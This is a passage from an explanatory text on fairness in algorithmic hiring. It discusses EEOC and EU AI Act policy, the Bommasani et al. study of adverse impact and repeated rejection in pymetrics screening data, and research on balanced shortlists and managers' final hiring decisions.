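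The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule seems to have appeared by the end of November.

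In July, the commission voted to stop collecting yearly figures on the race and sex of employees at larger companies, though that proposal also needs final approval, as Greene reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). The figures cover people who already have jobs, so they don't show selection rates or error rates, but they give the public a rough picture of which groups hold which kinds of job.

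Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, wants to keep the older approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable when software rejects qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. This is a complaint about true positive rates, although a case under that law begins with selection rates.

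The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that supply and use them. Those duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027. The Act doesn't require employers to equalize either selection rates or error rates.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on how hiring software treats groups in practice comes from pymetrics, a company whose online games screen job applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but couldn't veto the findings.

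Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. About 58 percent of applications led to a recommendation, and employers were unlikely to consider the others.

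Pymetrics's system treats applicants as "qualified" if they play its games as an employer's current employees do. If the employer had mostly hired from group A, the model could favor similar applicants and repeat that pattern. To prevent this, pymetrics tried to adjust each model before employers used it so that it would not have an adverse impact. Researchers whom the company paid to check seven models found that it had built this constraint into the models' training. The software was therefore made to keep groups' selection rates close, and it used the same cut-off of 0.5 for everyone.

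An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had pooled all the applications and found no group below the four-fifths line. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, but not when they examined each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (white: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
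| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts already allow for some of the many positions failing by chance. Without that correction, 136 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

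Pooling can hide a disparity in two ways. If the software recommends 70 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants for one job, and 30 and 50 percent for another with the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rates are equal. Pooling a few jobs that have large disparities with many that have small ones can also make the overall disparity look small. The second probably matters more here, since only 4 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

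Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. New York City lets a vendor pool its data from several employers, and the city's example calculation appears to merge all of the data, so an audit could miss disparities within individual positions.

About six in ten applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their totals are too low because they couldn't count those people and couldn't test positions where too few people answered. The ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race tend to do better or worse in the games than those who don't.

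#### What the disparities leave open

The study has no measure of how well applicants could do the job, so it can't show whether pymetrics satisfied equalized odds. Suppose a position recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. Both of these explanations fit:

| | White applicants | Black applicants, first explanation | Black applicants, second explanation |
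|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 35% |

In the first case, the error rates are equal and the disparity comes from a gap in qualification. In the second, the groups are equally qualified, but the software rejects twice as many of the qualified Black applicants. Better software would fix the second problem but not the first. The study also does not show whether the games predict performance or whom employers eventually hired.

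### When many employers reject the same person

Applicants often try several employers because one employer's mistake may not matter if another hires them. This is less true if the employers use the same software. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. In their own comparison, which accounts for each position's rejection rate, the researchers also found that more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance.

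The figure was 4 percent for people who applied to exactly ten positions, or about 21 of only 522 people. Five in six applicants in the data applied just once.

One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly would have the same results considered by every pymetrics employer they applied to in that time. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies with the same model.

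Another possible cause is that some people were weaker candidates whom separate employers would also have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers would probably agree about real applicants more often than they did about the invented ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the repeated rejection is due to sharing a vendor.

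A simulation gives some reason to doubt that the rejected people were unsuitable for everything. The researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and each got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. When simulated applicants tried only jobs linked to their real choices by other people who had applied to both, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

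#### Why this affects later qualification

The models in earlier sections treat hiring as one decision by one employer. With several employers, a person's chance of finding any job depends on whether the employers all make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone applies to four employers, each of which accepts 50 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones. The last row uses the earlier assumption that a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9 after getting a job and 0.6 otherwise.

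| | Four independent screens | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people with at least one offer | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| Unqualified people with at least one offer | 34.4% | 10.0% |
| Gain in the chance of a job from qualifying | 59.4 points | 40.0 points |
| Qualified people who stay qualified | 88.1% | 75.0% |

Each employer has the same true and false positive rates in both columns. If group A mostly applies to employers with independent screens and group B to employers that share a single screen, every employer can satisfy equalized odds while group B's qualified people find fewer jobs, lose more of their skills and have less reason to train. Statistical parity at each employer also allows this outcome.

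The effect on training can also be reversed. If each employer accepted 30 percent of unqualified applicants, qualifying would raise a person's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points with a shared screen but only 18 with independent screens. Under independent screens, most unqualified people would get a job anyway.

Real employers fall between these extremes, and the pymetrics records don't show whether repeated rejection was more common in some racial groups or what happened to people after a rejection. Bommasani and colleagues cite other research on the harm of long unemployment, and suggest that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work. Those people would then be missing from any comparison of applicants.

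### From the shortlist to the job

Most hiring software recommends candidates but doesn't hire them. Parasurama and Ipeirotis model what happens when the software must produce a balanced shortlist and a manager then chooses whoever seems best.

In the model, men and women are equally good on average, but fewer women apply. The software scores everyone and puts an equal number of top-scoring men and women on the shortlist. The manager isn't biased, has no diversity target, and scores the people on the shortlist again before hiring one of them.

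Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply and the shortlist has ten places. The five men are the best of 80 and the five women are the best of 20, so the men's scores are higher on average. The men would typically be around the 96th percentile of all applicants and the women around the 86th. Whether this matters depends on how closely the manager agrees with the software:

| | Chance that a woman gets the job, ordinary shortlist | Chance with a balanced shortlist |
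|---|---|---|
| The manager agrees completely with the software | 20% | 20% |
| The manager's opinion is unrelated to the software's score | 20% | 50% |

If the software and the manager agree completely, the manager hires the person with the highest score, who would have been on the shortlist anyway. Balancing the shortlist then changes who gets an interview but not who gets the job. The better the software predicts what managers want, the less a constraint on its shortlist affects who is hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also find that the result depends on the number of applicants, the share who are women, and whether the software predicts equally well for men and women.

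To see how much this matters in practice, they used records of 799,000 applicants for 3,600 jobs at eight technology firms. They trained one program to imitate the firms' résumé screeners and another to imitate their hiring managers, then simulated hiring with and without balanced shortlists. On average, balanced shortlists modestly raised the share of women among those hired, but the effect varied widely between types of job and was sometimes zero. The simulation assumes that managers would judge applicants the same way after the shortlist changed.

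Facebook had a similar problem without an algorithm. From 2016, its recruiters earned extra points when the company hired a candidate who added to its diversity. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned many of these candidates down. Many recruiters went back to their old methods.

Equal error rates on a shortlist can disappear in the same way. If software shortlists 80 percent of qualified applicants in each group, but managers hire half of those from group A and a quarter from group B, the true positive rates for hiring are 40 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B. To affect the long-run gap in qualification, the employer would have to equalize error rates in the final hiring decisions.
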